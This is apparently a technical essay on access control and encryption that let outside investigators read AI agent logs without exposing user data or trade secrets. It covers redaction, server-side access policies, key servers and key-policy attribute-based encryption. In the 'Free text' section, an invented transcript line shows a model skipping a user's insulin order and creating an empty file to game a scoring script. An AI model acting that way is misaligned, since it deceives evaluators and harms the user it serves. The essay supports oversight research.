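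The existence of a field can itself reveal information. Fett and colleagues give the example of a membership number that appears only if the person is a member. Their standard lists the hashes without a tree and lets the issuer add decoys, which are random hashes that correspond to no field. They make sense for someone showing a digital identity document to a stranger, but they would hinder an overseer such as Ben, who could no longer distinguish withheld evidence from decoys.

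*Selective Disclosure Profile for Agent Action Capsules* (Mih, 2026), another Internet-Draft, adapts the standard to records of AI agents' actions. One signed record can give a regulator every field and an auditing partner only the outcome. This nearly meets Shi and DiFranzo's request for separate views for different roles that all trace back to the same source record. Mih encourages decoys but requires some fields to stay readable, including the decision, the time and whether a human was involved. The checking software must also report how many rule-check results remain hidden. A fixed list of readable fields protects overseers better than the cryptography does, because it limits what the developer can hide. But Mih's list is too short for incident investigations, because it lets the producer conceal which agent and version acted.

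### Free text

Field-level access works well for tool calls, which already come in named parts. A reasoning transcript is mostly one long `text` field that contains most of what an investigator wants. R2 might contain this invented passage: "Maria Keller wants her insulin order moved to Friday. The scoring script gives full marks if the cache file exists, so I'll create an empty one and skip the order."

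The first sentence is user data. The second reveals how the developer's confidential test works and is also the best evidence that the model cheated. If the developer cuts the part about the scoring script, Ben can see that the model created an empty file but can't tell why. The developer could hash each sentence separately, for example with the nested tree described in *The Gordian Envelope Structured Data Format* (McNally and Allen, 2026). Ben could then verify where the cuts were, but he still couldn't judge the model's motive.

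*When Safety Checks Become Privacy Risks* (Luo, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example of an office agent that may read internal price documents but may send a customer only the public version of a quotation. To judge whether an email broke that instruction, an auditor needs the instruction, the recipient, the content and the content's source. Hiding any one of these could make the case impossible to decide.

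Luo and colleagues try to avoid the disclosure altogether. In their system, SealCall, software under the user's control converts the task, the proposed action and the history into numbers and encrypts them. An outside service then compares them with encrypted examples of unsafe actions without decrypting anything. On 1,252 proposed actions, SealCall reached an average F1 score of 0.840, where 1 would mean no missed cases and no false alarms. SealCall is useful for screening actions, but it performs only one fixed check. Ben still needs text because his questions will change as he reads.

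Developers can try to remove only the dangerous strings from that text, but secrets turn up in many places. *Soei* (2026) examined five months of one software developer's work with AI agents and found strings that looked like passwords or access keys in 1,326 records, from 16 of 45 sessions. Only 44 of these records were the human's prompts. The agents repeated the strings in 654 of their own messages and passed them into tools 628 times. After an automatic filter was applied, the stored log contained no such strings. This is encouraging for access keys, which have recognisable formats, but trade secrets have no standard format that a filter could search for.

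Removing exact phrases can also leave enough context for a reader to easily guess what was removed. In *Facts Without Rules* (2026), one output no longer contained the phrase "lost their job" but included a warning not to share the person's employment status. Another omitted a medical condition but described the request as "health related" and mentioned letters from a healthcare provider.

*RedAct* (2026) tests a way of redacting agents' transcripts to protect the know-how in them. The redaction removed 70.6 percent of the key items it was meant to protect, and kept between 91.0 and 96.6 percent of what *RedAct* counts as audit evidence, such as final answers and tool names. However, another agent that could copy from one transcript still succeeded 47.8 percent of the time with the redacted version, compared with 52.0 percent with the original. The audit evidence would help Ben reconstruct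 what an agent did, but he would learn much less from it about why.

### Who assigns the labels

The developer usually assigns the labels, because its software writes the records. In a system like Oswal's, an administrator could move the email subject from the payload tier to the policy tier with one change in a console. The permanent ledger would then store raw subjects, and there would be no refused request to alert anyone. As a safeguard, the customer's own software can set a limit, off by default, that hides more than the table requires but never less. Overseers would need the opposite, a limit on how much a developer can hide.

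Labels also go wrong when copies of the rules diverge. Oswal's Python client had its own copy of the tier table, which came to differ from the server's. In the current design, the main client sends a hash of the table it used, and the server compares this with the hash of its own table and records any mismatch in the ledger. *Transformation Evidence and Coverage Reconciliation for Auditable Data Disclosure* (Doğru, 2026) proposes a statement of which kinds of values were changed before disclosure and how, without the values themselves. With such a statement, Ben could see that the developer had replaced two names and cut one description of a test, and could object to the cut.

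Automatic labelling saves work when there are tens of thousands of messages, but it can make mistakes because the right label often depends on context. *RedactionBench* (2026) points out that the same information can be harmless in one setting and private in another. A hospital's name, for example, is usually harmless in a news summary but not in a message about someone's appointment. The paper also reports that none of the 30 most downloaded Hugging Face models for detecting personal information came from peer-reviewed work.

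Redaction software can also hide too much. *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring* (2026) examines wrong redactions in tutoring transcripts, where numbers that belong to the mathematics can look like personal details. The researchers no longer had access to the originals, so they used a language model to judge from context whether each redaction was right, and three of them reviewed its answers. An agent's log also contains many numbers, and an investigator may need some of them, such as a score or a port number.

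Committing to the records' digests before redaction allows a better check. An auditor with wider permission than Ben could open a random sample of the original records, confirm their digests, and count how often the labels hid safety evidence or exposed user data. The developer would have to keep the originals until the audit and let someone outside its staff draw the sample.

Labels can also get lost after a reader opens a record. *Facts Without Rules* measured how well limits on sharing survived when one AI agent summarised its work for another in free text. The score was about 0.80 on scenarios the researchers wrote and 0.47 on transcripts from elsewhere. Investigators who use AI agents to read for them, as METR's team did, should therefore attach the original labels to the summaries separately rather than ask the agents to pass them on.

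### What permitted fields reveal together

Even when every field is labelled correctly, a reader can still combine fields. The domain `customer.com` in one email reveals little, but a year of such domains shows whom an organisation deals with. Oswal acknowledges this problem but offers no fix. A server that checks each read separately would allow them all.

Two readers can also combine the fields they are each allowed to see. Ben might have access to the `country` field of a record and Chloe to its `text`, on the assumption that neither field alone identifies the user. Fett and colleagues warn that readers who compare what they received can tell that they hold the same signed document, even if they received different fields. For identity documents, Fett and colleagues suggest issuing several copies with different salts and keys. Separate copies would be awkward in an investigation, where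 colleagues need to know that they are discussing the same record.

*Agentic Witnessing* (2026) describes a system that limits how much an outsider can learn from confidential files. An auditing program runs in protected hardware, reads the files and answers the outsider's questions. The audited party sets how many questions the outsider can ask within a period and how many times the program can consult the files for each one. These limits make it harder to piece together a secret from many harmless answers. However, a developer could set the question limit so low that an investigator runs out before finding anything, so the overseer should negotiate it before the work starts.

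## Rules checked by a server at each read

A server can enforce an access policy without special encryption. It holds the records, and whenever a reader asks for one, it checks the policy and either sends the record or refuses. The server's designer has to decide where to keep the rules.

Lampson (1971), in *Protection*, described the options with a table called the access matrix. It has a row for each party that can act in the system and a column for each thing that needs protection. Each cell lists what that party may do with that thing. The five records and four readers of the running example fit into it like this:

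| | R1 | R2 | R3 | R4 | R5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | read | read | read | read | read |
| Ben | read | | | | |
| Chloe | | | | read | |
| Dev | | | | | read |

Twelve of the 20 cells are empty, and in a real store nearly all cells would be. A matrix for 100 readers and the 70,000 agent messages from the Hugging Face investigation would have seven million cells. A server could keep only the filled cells, in one list of entries such as "Ben, R1, read", and search the list at every request. Lampson thought this was usually impractical, partly because a public file would need an entry for every reader. Most systems instead split the matrix by column or by row.

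A column stored with its record is an access control list. R5's list names Ana and Dev. If R5's trade secrets leak, the developer can check that one list to see who could read R5. Finding out what Ben can read requires searching every record's list.

A row held by the reader is a set of capabilities, which are unforgeable tokens that each name a record and what the holder may do with it. Ben has one capability, for R1, so it is easy to see what he can read. To find out who can read R5, the server has to check every reader's tokens, which may be impossible if readers keep them on their own computers. Lampson relied on the most privileged part of the operating system to create capabilities. A server that deals with outsiders can sign them instead, and some signed tokens let a holder pass on part of their access to a colleague.

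A list of capabilities is useful to an overseer because it shows which records the overseer is allowed to read. If Ben holds a token for R1 and the server refuses it, he knows that something is wrong. But he may never learn that R1 exists if the permission is only in a list stored with R1.

Many systems combine the two by checking the access control list once and then giving the reader a capability for later reads, as happens when a program opens a file. This saves time, but the later reads aren't checked against the list. If Ana removes Ben from R1's list at noon, a capability he obtained that morning may still work. For AI agents that use tools, Surapani and colleagues favour complete mediation, which means checking every attempted access when it happens instead of relying on a broad credential issued at the start. Their advice also suits investigators whose AI agents may read thousands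 of records over several days.

### Roles, attributes and relationships

Lists of named people are hard to maintain. *Guide to Attribute Based Access Control (ABAC) Definition and Considerations* (Hu, Ferraiolo and colleagues, 2014) is the US government's standard guidance on the alternatives. It points out that a name stays on a list until someone prompts the record's owner to review it, so people accumulate outdated access over the years.

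In role-based access control, permissions belong to roles and people get them by joining a role. Sandhu, Coyne and colleagues (1996), in *Role-Based Access Control Models*, distinguish a role from a group: a group is usually just a set of users, while a role connects a set of users with a set of permissions. In the original 1992 model, according to NIST's *Role-Based Access Control*, a page by the US standards institute, roles are the only route to access. Ben's rule has two parts:

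`role "week 28 tool-call reviewer" may read R1`
`Ben holds the role "week 28 tool-call reviewer"`

The developer can look up R5's roles and then their members, or Ben's roles and then their permissions, and both lookups are quick. Roles become awkward when a policy combines several conditions. With three types of record and a separate role for each type and week, one year needs 156 roles, even without incident tags or end dates. Hu and colleagues call this problem by its common name, "role explosion".

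Attribute-based access control replaces the many roles with a general rule. When a request arrives, the server compares the reader's attributes, the record's labels and circumstances such as the date with that rule. One rule can cover both Ben and Chloe:

`allow reading if`
`record type is among the reader's assigned types`
`AND record week is among the reader's assigned weeks`
`AND today is no later than the reader's end date`

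Ben's attributes are "tool calls", "week 28" and "31 August". When Chloe joins, somebody gives her the attributes "reasoning transcripts" and "week 29" and an end date, without changing the rule or the records. The policy is stored centrally, separate from readers and records, and depends on the attributes of both. Hu and colleagues treat access control lists and roles as special cases that use a single attribute, the reader's identity or role.

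This rule can give too much access to someone with more than one assignment. Suppose Chloe falls ill and Ben does her work as well as his own. His types are now tool calls and reasoning transcripts, and his weeks are 28 and 29. The rule lets him read R1 and R4, as intended, but also R2, which contains user data, and R3. To prevent this, the server should store each assignment as a pair, "tool calls from week 28" and "reasoning transcripts from week 29", and require a record to match one whole pair.

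General rules also make both of the earlier questions take a lot of computation to answer. The server has to test every known reader to find out who can read R5, and every record to find out what Ben can read. Hu and colleagues consider it a main benefit that people the record's owner never anticipated can gain access if they have the right attributes. This makes sharing convenient, but it also makes it harder to list the possible readers.

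Hu and colleagues describe a way to protect the labels that such a rule relies on, in which someone hashes each of a record's labels and signs the collection of hashes. If the developer later removed the incident tag from R5, the signature would no longer match. But the signature can't show that a tag is missing if the developer never added it.

Relationship-based access control follows links between people, groups and objects. Google uses it for Drive, Photos, YouTube and other services, through a system that Pang, Cáceres and colleagues, in *Zanzibar*, described in 2019. Zanzibar stores each link as a short entry called a relation tuple, which gives an object, a relation and a user or group. Real entries identify users by number, but with a name for readability, Ben's access to R1 looks like this:

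`group:toolcall-team#member@ben`
`folder:toolcalls-w28#viewer@group:toolcall-team#member`
`record:R1#parent@folder:toolcalls-w28#...`

The first line makes Ben a member of a team, the second lets the team view a folder, and the third places R1 in that folder. A general setting lets anyone who can view a folder view its contents. When Ben asks for R1, the server follows the links from the record to the folder, then to the team, then to Ben. If Ana links R3 to Dev's incident in week 31, she adds one entry that also places R3 in the incident folder, so Dev can read R3. The entries have no field for an end date, so someone has to remove Ben from the team when his investigation closes.

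Zanzibar's Expand function returns everyone with access to an object, including those who have it through nested groups. Listing everything a given person can read requires an index from people to objects. *What is Google Zanzibar?*, OpenFGA's explanation of the design its software implements, treats this reverse lookup as one of the two basic queries such a system handles.

Server checks are fast enough to run at each read. In 2019 Zanzibar held more than two trillion access control lists and performed millions of checks a second, over 95 percent of them within 10 milliseconds. The store for an AI investigation would be far smaller.

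### Policies that travel with a copy

None of these servers can control a copy of a record after it leaves. *Sticky Policies*, by Pearson and Casassa Mont, starts from the observation that organisations often protect personal data well internally, but that the risk of misuse grows once the data passes to another organisation. A sticky policy is a set of conditions that travels with the data. If the developer exported R1 to Ben's employer, the file might carry the conditions "week 28 tool-call team only" and "delete by 31 August".

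Sticky policies are one of the few ideas that address the duty in Article 78 of the EU AI Act to delete data after use. But a condition attached to a file works only if the receiving organisation's software applies it, so Pearson and Casassa Mont want technical enforcement in addition to contracts. One way to provide this is to encrypt the file and make every reader request the key from a server.

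### A server that holds only keys

A key server doesn't need to store any records. The records can sit in encrypted form with the developer, in a commercial data centre or even on Ben's laptop, and the server decides who gets the keys. Most such systems use envelope encryption. The developer's software encrypts each record with a new random key, the data key. The key server then encrypts, or wraps, the data key with a master key that never leaves the server, and the wrapped key is small enough to store beside the record:

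`R1 as stored = labels`
`+ encrypt(data key 1, contents of R1)`
`+ encrypt(master key, data key 1)`

A read of R1 then goes as follows:

1. Ben's software fetches the encrypted record, its labels and the wrapped key.
2. It proves Ben's identity to the key server and sends the labels and the wrapped key.
3. The server checks that these labels belong to this wrapped key, and that Ben may read tool calls from week 28.
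4. The server enters Ben, R1 and the time in the read log.
5. It unwraps the data key and returns it over an encrypted connection.
6. Ben's software decrypts R1 and erases the data key.

Without the check on the labels in step 3, Ben could send the wrapped key of R3 with the labels of R1, and the server would unwrap it for him. The server can prevent this by signing the labels and the wrapped key together when it first wraps the key. Step 6 is harder to enforce because it happens on Ben's computer, where he could keep the data key or save the text.

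### Keypad: a log entry before every key

Geambasu, John and colleagues built a key server of this sort in 2011 to protect files on stolen laptops and lost USB sticks, and measured it in detail in *Keypad*. Ordinary disk encryption can fail without the owner noticing. They mention a USB stick with prison inmates' medical information that went missing together with a note of its password. With Keypad, the owner can see which files someone opened after the loss and block access to the rest.

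Keypad encrypts each file with its own data key and stores that key in the file's header, encrypted with a second key held on a remote server. Each file has a different remote key. To open a file, the client software reads a random identifier from the header and asks the server for the matching remote key. The server logs the identifier and the time before it replies. A thief who knows the owner's password and uses his own software still needs the remote key, so his request is logged. If the owner reports the loss, the server stops giving out keys. This works even for a USB stick, which can't receive commands over a network.

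A random identifier means little to a person reading the log, so a second server keeps a permanent list of file names and other descriptions. Without further protection, a thief could corrupt this list. Suppose the owner saves a tax return but the network fails before the file's name reaches the server. The thief could then register the file as `/tmp/download`, and anyone reading the log would think he had opened something harmless.

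Keypad prevents this with identity-based encryption, a form of public-key encryption in which any string of text can serve as the public key. When a file gets a new name, the client encrypts the data key again, using the name and the identifier as the public key. Only the server can produce the matching private key, and it needs the name to do so. A thief who gives a false name receives a private key that doesn't open the file. The same method could tie a record's labels to its key, so that nobody could open the record under false labels.

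Checking rules at a server makes every file access wait for the network. Keypad reduces this delay in three ways. It keeps keys in memory for up to 100 seconds. After three requests for keys from the same folder, it fetches the folder's other keys in advance. It also lets the user keep working with a file for one second while the server confirms the file's new name.

Geambasu and colleagues tested Keypad on a demanding job, compiling the Apache web server, which involved 75,744 reads and writes. With the 100-second memory alone, only 486 of them contacted the key server. The job took 112 seconds on EncFS, the encrypted file system that Keypad extends. Keypad added 2.8 percent to that time on a local network and 4.3 percent on a wireless one. With a network delay of 300 milliseconds, typical of a 3G mobile connection at the time, the job took 2.7 times as long as on EncFS.

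The researchers also compared Keypad with NFS, a system in which the server holds the files themselves. On a local network, Keypad took 75 percent longer than NFS because NFS did no encryption. With a network delay of 2 milliseconds, NFS was slightly slower than Keypad, and at 300 milliseconds it took 36.4 times as long. One of the researchers also used Keypad on his own laptop for 12 days with a simulated delay of 300 milliseconds, and noticed no slowdown in everyday work such as browsing and email.

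Keeping keys in memory, where there were 38 on average at any moment, weakens the guarantee a little. A thief might extract them from a running laptop, so the owner has to treat a file as exposed if its key appears in the log at any time from 100 seconds before the loss onwards. If a file does not appear in the log from that point on, nobody has opened it since. The log can also include files that nobody opened, because Keypad fetches some keys that nobody uses. When the researchers imitated a thief searching through email, they found three false entries for 30 keys.

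The guarantee assumes that the servers are honest and that the laptop worked as intended until it was lost. But an outsider like Ben controls his own computer the whole time, and he could change its software to keep the data key for R1. The server would then log his first read of R1 but not later ones. If his software fetched keys in advance, the server would also have to check each of those keys against his policy, and the log could list records he never opened as read.

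Delays matter more to an investigator than to an office worker because an investigator may read many more records. If an AI agent requested the keys to all the transcripts, messages and files in the Hugging Face investigation one at a time, with a delay of 300 milliseconds for each, it would wait about six hours in total. With a delay of 2 milliseconds, it would wait less than two and a half minutes. A key server for overseers should therefore accept requests in batches.

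### Sending the question to the data

*Data Station* (Xia, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) describes a data escrow, an intermediary that holds data for several organisations. A user asks it to run a program on the data and usually receives only the result, not the records. Each policy names a person, a program and a piece of data. The developer could allow Ben, for example, to run a program that counts how many tool calls in week 28 contacted Hugging Face, without letting him read any of them.

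In Data Station, the data's owner chooses each item's initial access level. A sealed item is invisible, and no program can access it without an explicit policy. In "enclave" mode, programs may use the item, but Data Station withholds any result that depends on it until the owner agrees to release the result. The release request identifies the program and who ran it. An item is open to a user once a policy names both the item and the user.

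Data Station can run on a computer whose operator the participants don't trust. It uses AMD processors that keep a program's memory encrypted so that the operator can't read it. The processors can also prove to outsiders which software is running. Xia and colleagues report overheads up to two orders of magnitude lower than alternatives that also keep data encrypted end to end. The participants still have to trust AMD's hardware and the operating system, and Data Station doesn't protect against an operator who damages its stored files or shuts it down.

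Data Station would work well for questions an investigator can settle in advance, such as how often a monitor raised an alert, but most incident investigations are less predictable. The METR team used AI agents to read transcripts, and large language models normally run on graphics processors, which Data Station doesn't support. A program that copies a record to the user would avoid this problem, but Ben would then be reading the record directly.

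Data Station's rules also favour the data's owner, who in AI oversight is usually the developer under examination. The log records every attempt to use the data, and owners can see all entries about their own items. An outside auditor can read the log only if every participant signs a contract. The developer could therefore see what Ben was investigating while keeping a regulator from reading the log by refusing to sign. After a restart, Data Station can't resume until all the participants have sent their keys again, so a developer could also halt an investigation by withholding its keys.

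### Who should run the server

Servers are good at preventing over-reading. If Ben asks for R3, the server refuses, provided that R3's labels and his policy are correct. A server can also run any program before it answers. As an exercise, Lampson suggests a grading program that gives each student at most three tries. Similarly, a server could limit how many records Ben reads in a day, or withhold a field that would identify a user when combined with those he has already seen. Servers also handle stale access well, because once the operator removes a permission, the next request fails, apart from short delays while copies of the permissions are updated.

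Whoever runs the server can still silently withhold or alter records. If the developer runs a server that holds readable records, it can leave R1 out of Ben's search results, change a sentence before sending R4 to Chloe, or delete a line from the read log. Letting an outsider decide on requests does not prevent this. Hu and colleagues separate the part of a system that decides on a request from the part that carries out the decision. METR could run the deciding part and approve Ben's request, but the developer could still have its server respond that no such record exists.

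In 1971, Lampson considered a similar conflict over whether an object's owner should be able to take away other people's access to it. He called the question unresolved, but proposed that if owners could do this, there should be an exception for anyone whose access is marked "protected". Its main use was to stop a faulty program from locking out the debugger examining it. Dev needs the same protection from the developer, but a mark in a database works only if the developer can't edit the database.

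An independent host could store the readable records instead. The developer then couldn't change a record after delivering it or refuse Ben access to it, but it could still fail to deliver the record. The host would also hold user data and trade secrets from perhaps several competing developers, which would make it a very attractive target. OpenAI and Anthropic would probably resist this arrangement because they worry so much about leaks to competitors.

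A less drastic option is to leave the encrypted records with the developer and give the keys to an independent body. That body can't read records it doesn't have, and the developer can't secretly refuse Ben a key or edit the log of his requests. But the developer wrote the records and may keep readable copies, so the arrangement controls only what outsiders read. The developer could also delete the encrypted records or decline to send them. To prevent that, it could send them to Ben or a storage company as soon as they exist, before anyone knows which ones an investigation will need. But if the master key leaked, all those copies would become readable.

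Keypad divides trust further by letting different companies run its two servers. The company that holds the keys sees only random identifiers, and the company that holds the file names doesn't see when anyone opens the files. A key server that enforces policies needs more information than Keypad's, because it uses a record's type and week to decide whether Ben may read it.

Two organisations can also share control of the keys. If they wrap the data key in two layers, one each, Ben needs both to agree. Either can then block him, and he can read more than he should only if both allow it. If each instead wraps its own copy of the data key, Ben needs only one of them. Neither can block him alone, but one careless or dishonest organisation is enough to let him read too much. Requiring both suits access that depends on the developer's consent, as the outside evaluators' access did in 2026. Dev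 has a legal right to the records, so the developer should not hold one of the two keys he needs.

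## Policy in the reader's key: key-policy encryption

A key server has to be running and trustworthy each time someone reads a record. Attribute-based encryption (ABE) avoids this by building the access policy into the encryption. In key-policy ABE (KP-ABE), each record has labels and each reader's key contains a policy. The key decrypts exactly the records whose labels satisfy the policy, so nobody has to rule on individual requests.

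Ordinary encryption makes it hard to give a reader access to only some of the records in a log. Suppose the developer encrypts all five records in the running example with the same key, and Ben asks for the tool calls from week 28. The developer can find and decrypt R1 for him, but then he depends on the organisation he is investigating to search honestly. It can instead give him the key, but that key also decrypts the user data in R2 and the trade secrets in R5. If each record has its own key, somebody has to pick out the right keys for every reader, possibly from tens of thousands.

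Vipul Goyal, Omkant Pandey, Amit Sahai and Brent Waters published KP-ABE in 2006 and named sharing audit logs as one use for it. Waters had already helped design a log that partly solved this problem.

### One key for each keyword

*Building an Encrypted and Searchable Audit Log* (Waters, Balfanz and colleagues, 2004) describes an encrypted log of database queries that investigators could search by keyword. The design avoids decrypting the whole log for each search, because that would expose records unrelated to the investigation. It would also force the holder of the decryption key, the party that most needs protection from attack, to process large amounts of data online.

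Their design gives a master secret to an "audit escrow agent", who issues keys for single keywords. It uses identity-based encryption, the method from Keypad in which any text can serve as a public key. If R1 belonged to this log and had the keywords `type: tool call` and `week: 28`, the process would go like this:

1. The log server picks a new symmetric key and encrypts R1's contents with it.
2. For each keyword, the server encrypts a fixed marker followed by the symmetric key, using the keyword as the public key. It stores the results as tags on R1 and erases the symmetric key.
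3. An investigator asks for access to tool calls. If the escrow agent approves, it derives the private key for `type: tool call` and hands it over.
4. The investigator's software tries this private key on the tags of every record. When a result begins with the marker, the rest of it is the symmetric key, and the record opens.

The tags don't reveal which keywords they contain. The log server holds no secrets, so a hacker who takes it over can't read the entries already stored there. Waters and colleagues had considered a faster scheme in which each server kept its own secret, but anyone who stole that secret could have searched and decrypted that server's entries.

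They also describe a variant that leaves the symmetric key out of the tags. An investigator can then find the matching records but has to go back to the escrow agent to open them. In AI oversight, this would let Ben report how many records match before anyone decides whether he may read them.

On a 2.8 GHz Pentium IV, the server took 180 milliseconds to encrypt a tag for a new keyword and 5 milliseconds for one it had seen before, because it could reuse part of the calculation. Searching took 81 milliseconds per entry. At that speed, searching the 70,000 agent messages from the Hugging Face investigation would take a little over an hour and a half.

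The main weakness is that each key matches one exact keyword. The example entry in the paper records the time to the second, so access to a whole week would require 604,800 keys. Using the week as a keyword solves that problem but still doesn't give Ben the right access. A key for tool calls opens R1 and R3, and a key for week 28 opens R1 and R2. The server could add a combined keyword, "tool call, week 28", when it writes R1, but someone would have to predict every combination an investigator might need. A record with ten labels has 1,023 possible combinations. With KP-ABE, nobody has to predict them, because whoever issues the key combines the labels at that point.

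### Four algorithms

Hu (2023), in *Overview and Considerations of Access Control Based on Attribute Encryption*, a report that NIST reissued with updates that December, describes the four algorithms that make up KP-ABE:

| Algorithm | Who runs it | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setup | key authority | list of possible labels | public values and a secret main key |
| Encryption | log writer | record, its labels, public values | encrypted record |
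| Key generation | key authority | reader's policy, main key | reader's private key |
| Decryption | reader | encrypted record, private key | the record, if its labels satisfy the policy |

The log writer can encrypt R1 in week 28 without knowing about Ben. When his investigation starts, the key authority issues him a key for "tool call AND week 28", and nobody has to change the stored record. Encrypting R1 separately for each reader would require a list of readers in advance, and Chloe, who joins later, would not be on it.

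### Bilinear maps

KP-ABE hides secret numbers in exponents. In a suitable mathematical group, anyone can compute g^a from g and a, but nobody knows a practical way to recover a from g and g^a. For ABE, the group elements are usually points on an elliptic curve. Anyone can add two hidden numbers by multiplying the elements that contain them, because g^a · g^b = g^(a+b), but nobody knows a practical way to multiply two hidden numbers, which would mean getting g^(ab) from g^a and g^b.

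A bilinear map, also called a pairing, makes one such multiplication possible. It takes two elements of the group and produces an element of another group, with the exponents multiplied:

`e(g^a, g^b) = e(g, g)^(ab)`

For example, e(g^3, g^5) equals e(g, g)^15. Someone can compute the left side without knowing the 3 or the 5, and without learning the 15. The result is in a different group, which the map doesn't accept as input, so nobody can apply the map again to multiply in a third hidden number. KP-ABE depends on both the multiplication and this limit.

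### The 2006 construction

During setup, the key authority picks a random secret number t_i for each possible label i, and one more secret number, y, for the whole system. It keeps all these numbers as the main key and publishes:

`T_i = g^(t_i) for each label i`
`Y = e(g, g)^y`

The running example needs six labels: three record types, two weeks and the incident tag, so the authority publishes six values of T_i and one Y.

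To encrypt a record, the log writer picks a new random number s. It uses this number to mask a short message M, from which it derives the symmetric key for the record's contents. R1 then carries:

`labels: tool call, week 28`
`M · Y^s`
`T_toolcall^s and T_week28^s`

Anyone who can compute Y^s can divide it out and recover M. To let Ben do this for the right records only, the authority splits y into shares, one for each condition in his policy. In the formulas, x stands for one of these conditions and q_x(0) for its share. If the condition requires label i, the authority gives Ben this key part:

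`D_x = g^(q_x(0) / t_i)`

Ben's software pairs each part of his key with the part of the record that has the same label:

`e(g^(q_x(0) / t_i), g^(t_i · s)) = e(g, g)^(s · q_x(0))`

The secret t_i cancels out only if both parts belong to the same label. If Ben tries his week 28 part on a record from week 29, two different secrets remain, so the result is useless. If he has all the shares his policy requires, he can combine the results into e(g, g)^(s · y), which equals Y^s, and recover M.

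### A worked example with two colluding readers

As a small example of the splitting, suppose y is 7 and all arithmetic is modulo 11, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 11. A real system uses a prime number with dozens of digits instead of 11.

For Ben's policy, the authority draws a random straight line that has the value 7 at x = 0, such as q(x) = 7 + 3x. His share for "tool call" is q(1) = 10. His share for "week 28" is q(2) = 13, which is 2 modulo 11. Two points determine a line, so the two shares together give its value at 0:

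`q(0) = 2 · q(1) − q(2) = 2 · 10 − 2 = 18 = 7 (modulo 11)`

One share alone reveals nothing about y, because a line through that point can have any value at 0. The multipliers 2 and −1 come from Lagrange interpolation, which *User Collusion Avoidance Scheme for Privacy-Preserving Decentralized Key-Policy Attribute-Based Encryption* (2016) gives in general form. The multiplier for the share at position i is the product of (0 − j)/(i − j) over the other positions j. For the share at position 1, that is (0 − 2)/(1 − 2) = 2.

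Chloe's policy is "reasoning transcript AND week 29". The authority draws a new line for her, q(x) = 7 + 5x, which gives the shares 1 and 6.

Neither of them may read R3, a tool call from week 29. But Ben has a share for "tool call" and Chloe has one for "week 29", so they might try to open R3 together. They might also try R2, the reasoning transcript with user data from week 28. The table shows what happens:

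| Shares in use | Position 1 | Position 2 | Result modulo 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben's, for R1 | tool call: 10 | week 28: 2 | 2 · 10 − 2 = 7 |
| Chloe's, for R4 | reasoning transcript: 1 | week 29: 6 | 2 · 1 − 6 = 7 |
| Pooled, for R3 | tool call (Ben): 10 | week 29 (Chloe): 6 | 2 · 10 − 6 = 3 |
| Pooled, for R2 | reasoning transcript (Chloe): 1 | week 28 (Ben): 2 | 2 · 1 − 2 = 0 |

The pooled shares fail because they come from different lines. If Ben's line has slope a and Chloe's has slope b, their result for R3 is 7 + 2(a − b), which is correct only if the slopes are equal. That would happen fairly often with 11 possible slopes, but the chance is negligible with a prime of realistic size.

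Real keys hide the shares in exponents. Ben's key contains only g^(10/t_toolcall) and g^(2/t_week28). If he knew that his shares were 10 and 2, he could work out that y is 7, then use y and the parts of his key to unmask any record labelled either "tool call" or "week 28", including R2 and R3. Suppose the log writer chose s = 4 for R1. Ben's two pairings produce e(g, g)^7 and e(g, g)^8, because 4 · 10 = 40, which is 7 modulo 11, and 4 · 2 = 8. He squares the first result and divides by the second to get e(g, g)^6. This is Y^s, because 7 · 4 = 28, which is also 6 modulo 11. It unmasks R1 but no other record, since each has its own s.

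### Larger policies

For an OR, the authority gives every branch the same value. Ana's policy can be "tool call OR reasoning transcript OR monitoring alert", which opens all five records. If Ben takes over Chloe's work as well as his own, his new key can have the policy "(tool call AND week 28) OR (reasoning transcript AND week 29)". This key opens R1 and R4 but not R2 or R3, which avoids the error that a simple server rule caused in the same situation. Dev's policy has only one condition, the incident tag, so Dev's single share is 7.

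Three conditions joined by AND require a curve with a squared term. If Chloe's policy also named a training run, q(x) = 7 + 5x + 2x² would give the shares 3, 3 and 7. The multipliers would become 3, −3 and 1, and 3 · 3 − 3 · 3 + 7 is again 7. For a policy that requires any two of three labels, the authority puts three shares on a straight line.

Policies in the 2006 scheme cannot use NOT. *Key-Policy Multi-Authority Attribute-Based Encryption* (2014) calls such policies monotonic, meaning that if a set of labels grants access, the same set with extra labels does too. A key for "tool call AND NOT user data" is therefore impossible. The usual workaround is to give suitable records a positive label, such as "checked, no user data", and require that label in the policy. The key then cannot decrypt unchecked records, which is the safer default for users.

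Date ranges are also awkward. Access to four weeks requires an OR over four weekly labels, and access to a year requires 52. Extra labels for months and quarters would shorten these policies.

### Security and cost

Goyal, Pandey, Sahai and Waters proved their scheme selectively secure, which is a limited form of security. Hu explains that in this model an attacker must name the labels of the record under attack before seeing the system's public values. The attacker may then collect many keys, as long as none opens that record, and wins by telling which of two chosen messages the record contains. The proof covers collusion because the attacker can hold many keys at once. It assumes that nobody can efficiently combine three hidden numbers into e(g, g)^(abc), given only g^a, g^b and g^c. A pairing can multiply two of the hidden numbers but not all three.

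A real attacker would look at the system first and choose a target afterwards. This gap matters less for an AI log with few labels. Three record types, 52 weeks and an optional incident tag allow 312 sets of labels. Guessing the attacker's target among them in the proof weakens the guarantee by a factor of at most 312, which is small by cryptographic standards. With 50 independent yes-or-no labels, the factor would exceed 10^15, and the guarantee would mean very little.

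Newer schemes avoid the problem. Chase and Agrawal (2017) describe the schemes in *FAME*, one of which is key-policy, as the first ABE schemes to be fully secure under a standard assumption without restricting the type of policy or the labels. A fully secure scheme remains secure even if the attacker chooses the target after seeing the public values. A developer adopting KP-ABE today has little reason to use the 2006 version, although it remains the easiest to explain.

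The computation and storage needed for encryption depend on the number of labels, not the number of readers. In the 2006 scheme, encrypting R1 adds one group element for each of its two labels and one for the masked message. Ben needs two pairings to open it, one for each condition he satisfies. His software can read the labels, so unlike the 2004 search tool, it doesn't have to try his key on every record.

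The number of public values also grows with the number of possible labels. The authority has to list the labels during setup and publish 57 values for a year of records with three types, 52 weeks and an incident tag. Hu notes that a variant with a hash function keeps the public values at a fixed size. *FABEO Fast Attribute Based Encryption with Optimal Security* (2023) compares several schemes and finds that the 2006 version supports neither arbitrary labels nor fast decryption, while FABEO and the scheme by Chase and Agrawal support both.

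Recent timings suggest that speed is no longer the main obstacle. *ABEAT* (2026) describes an ABE system for anonymous group messages. Encrypting a message for 100 recipients took about 1.4 times as long as with ordinary public-key encryption alone, but produced shorter ciphertexts. These figures come from messaging, so they are only a rough guide to performance on logs.

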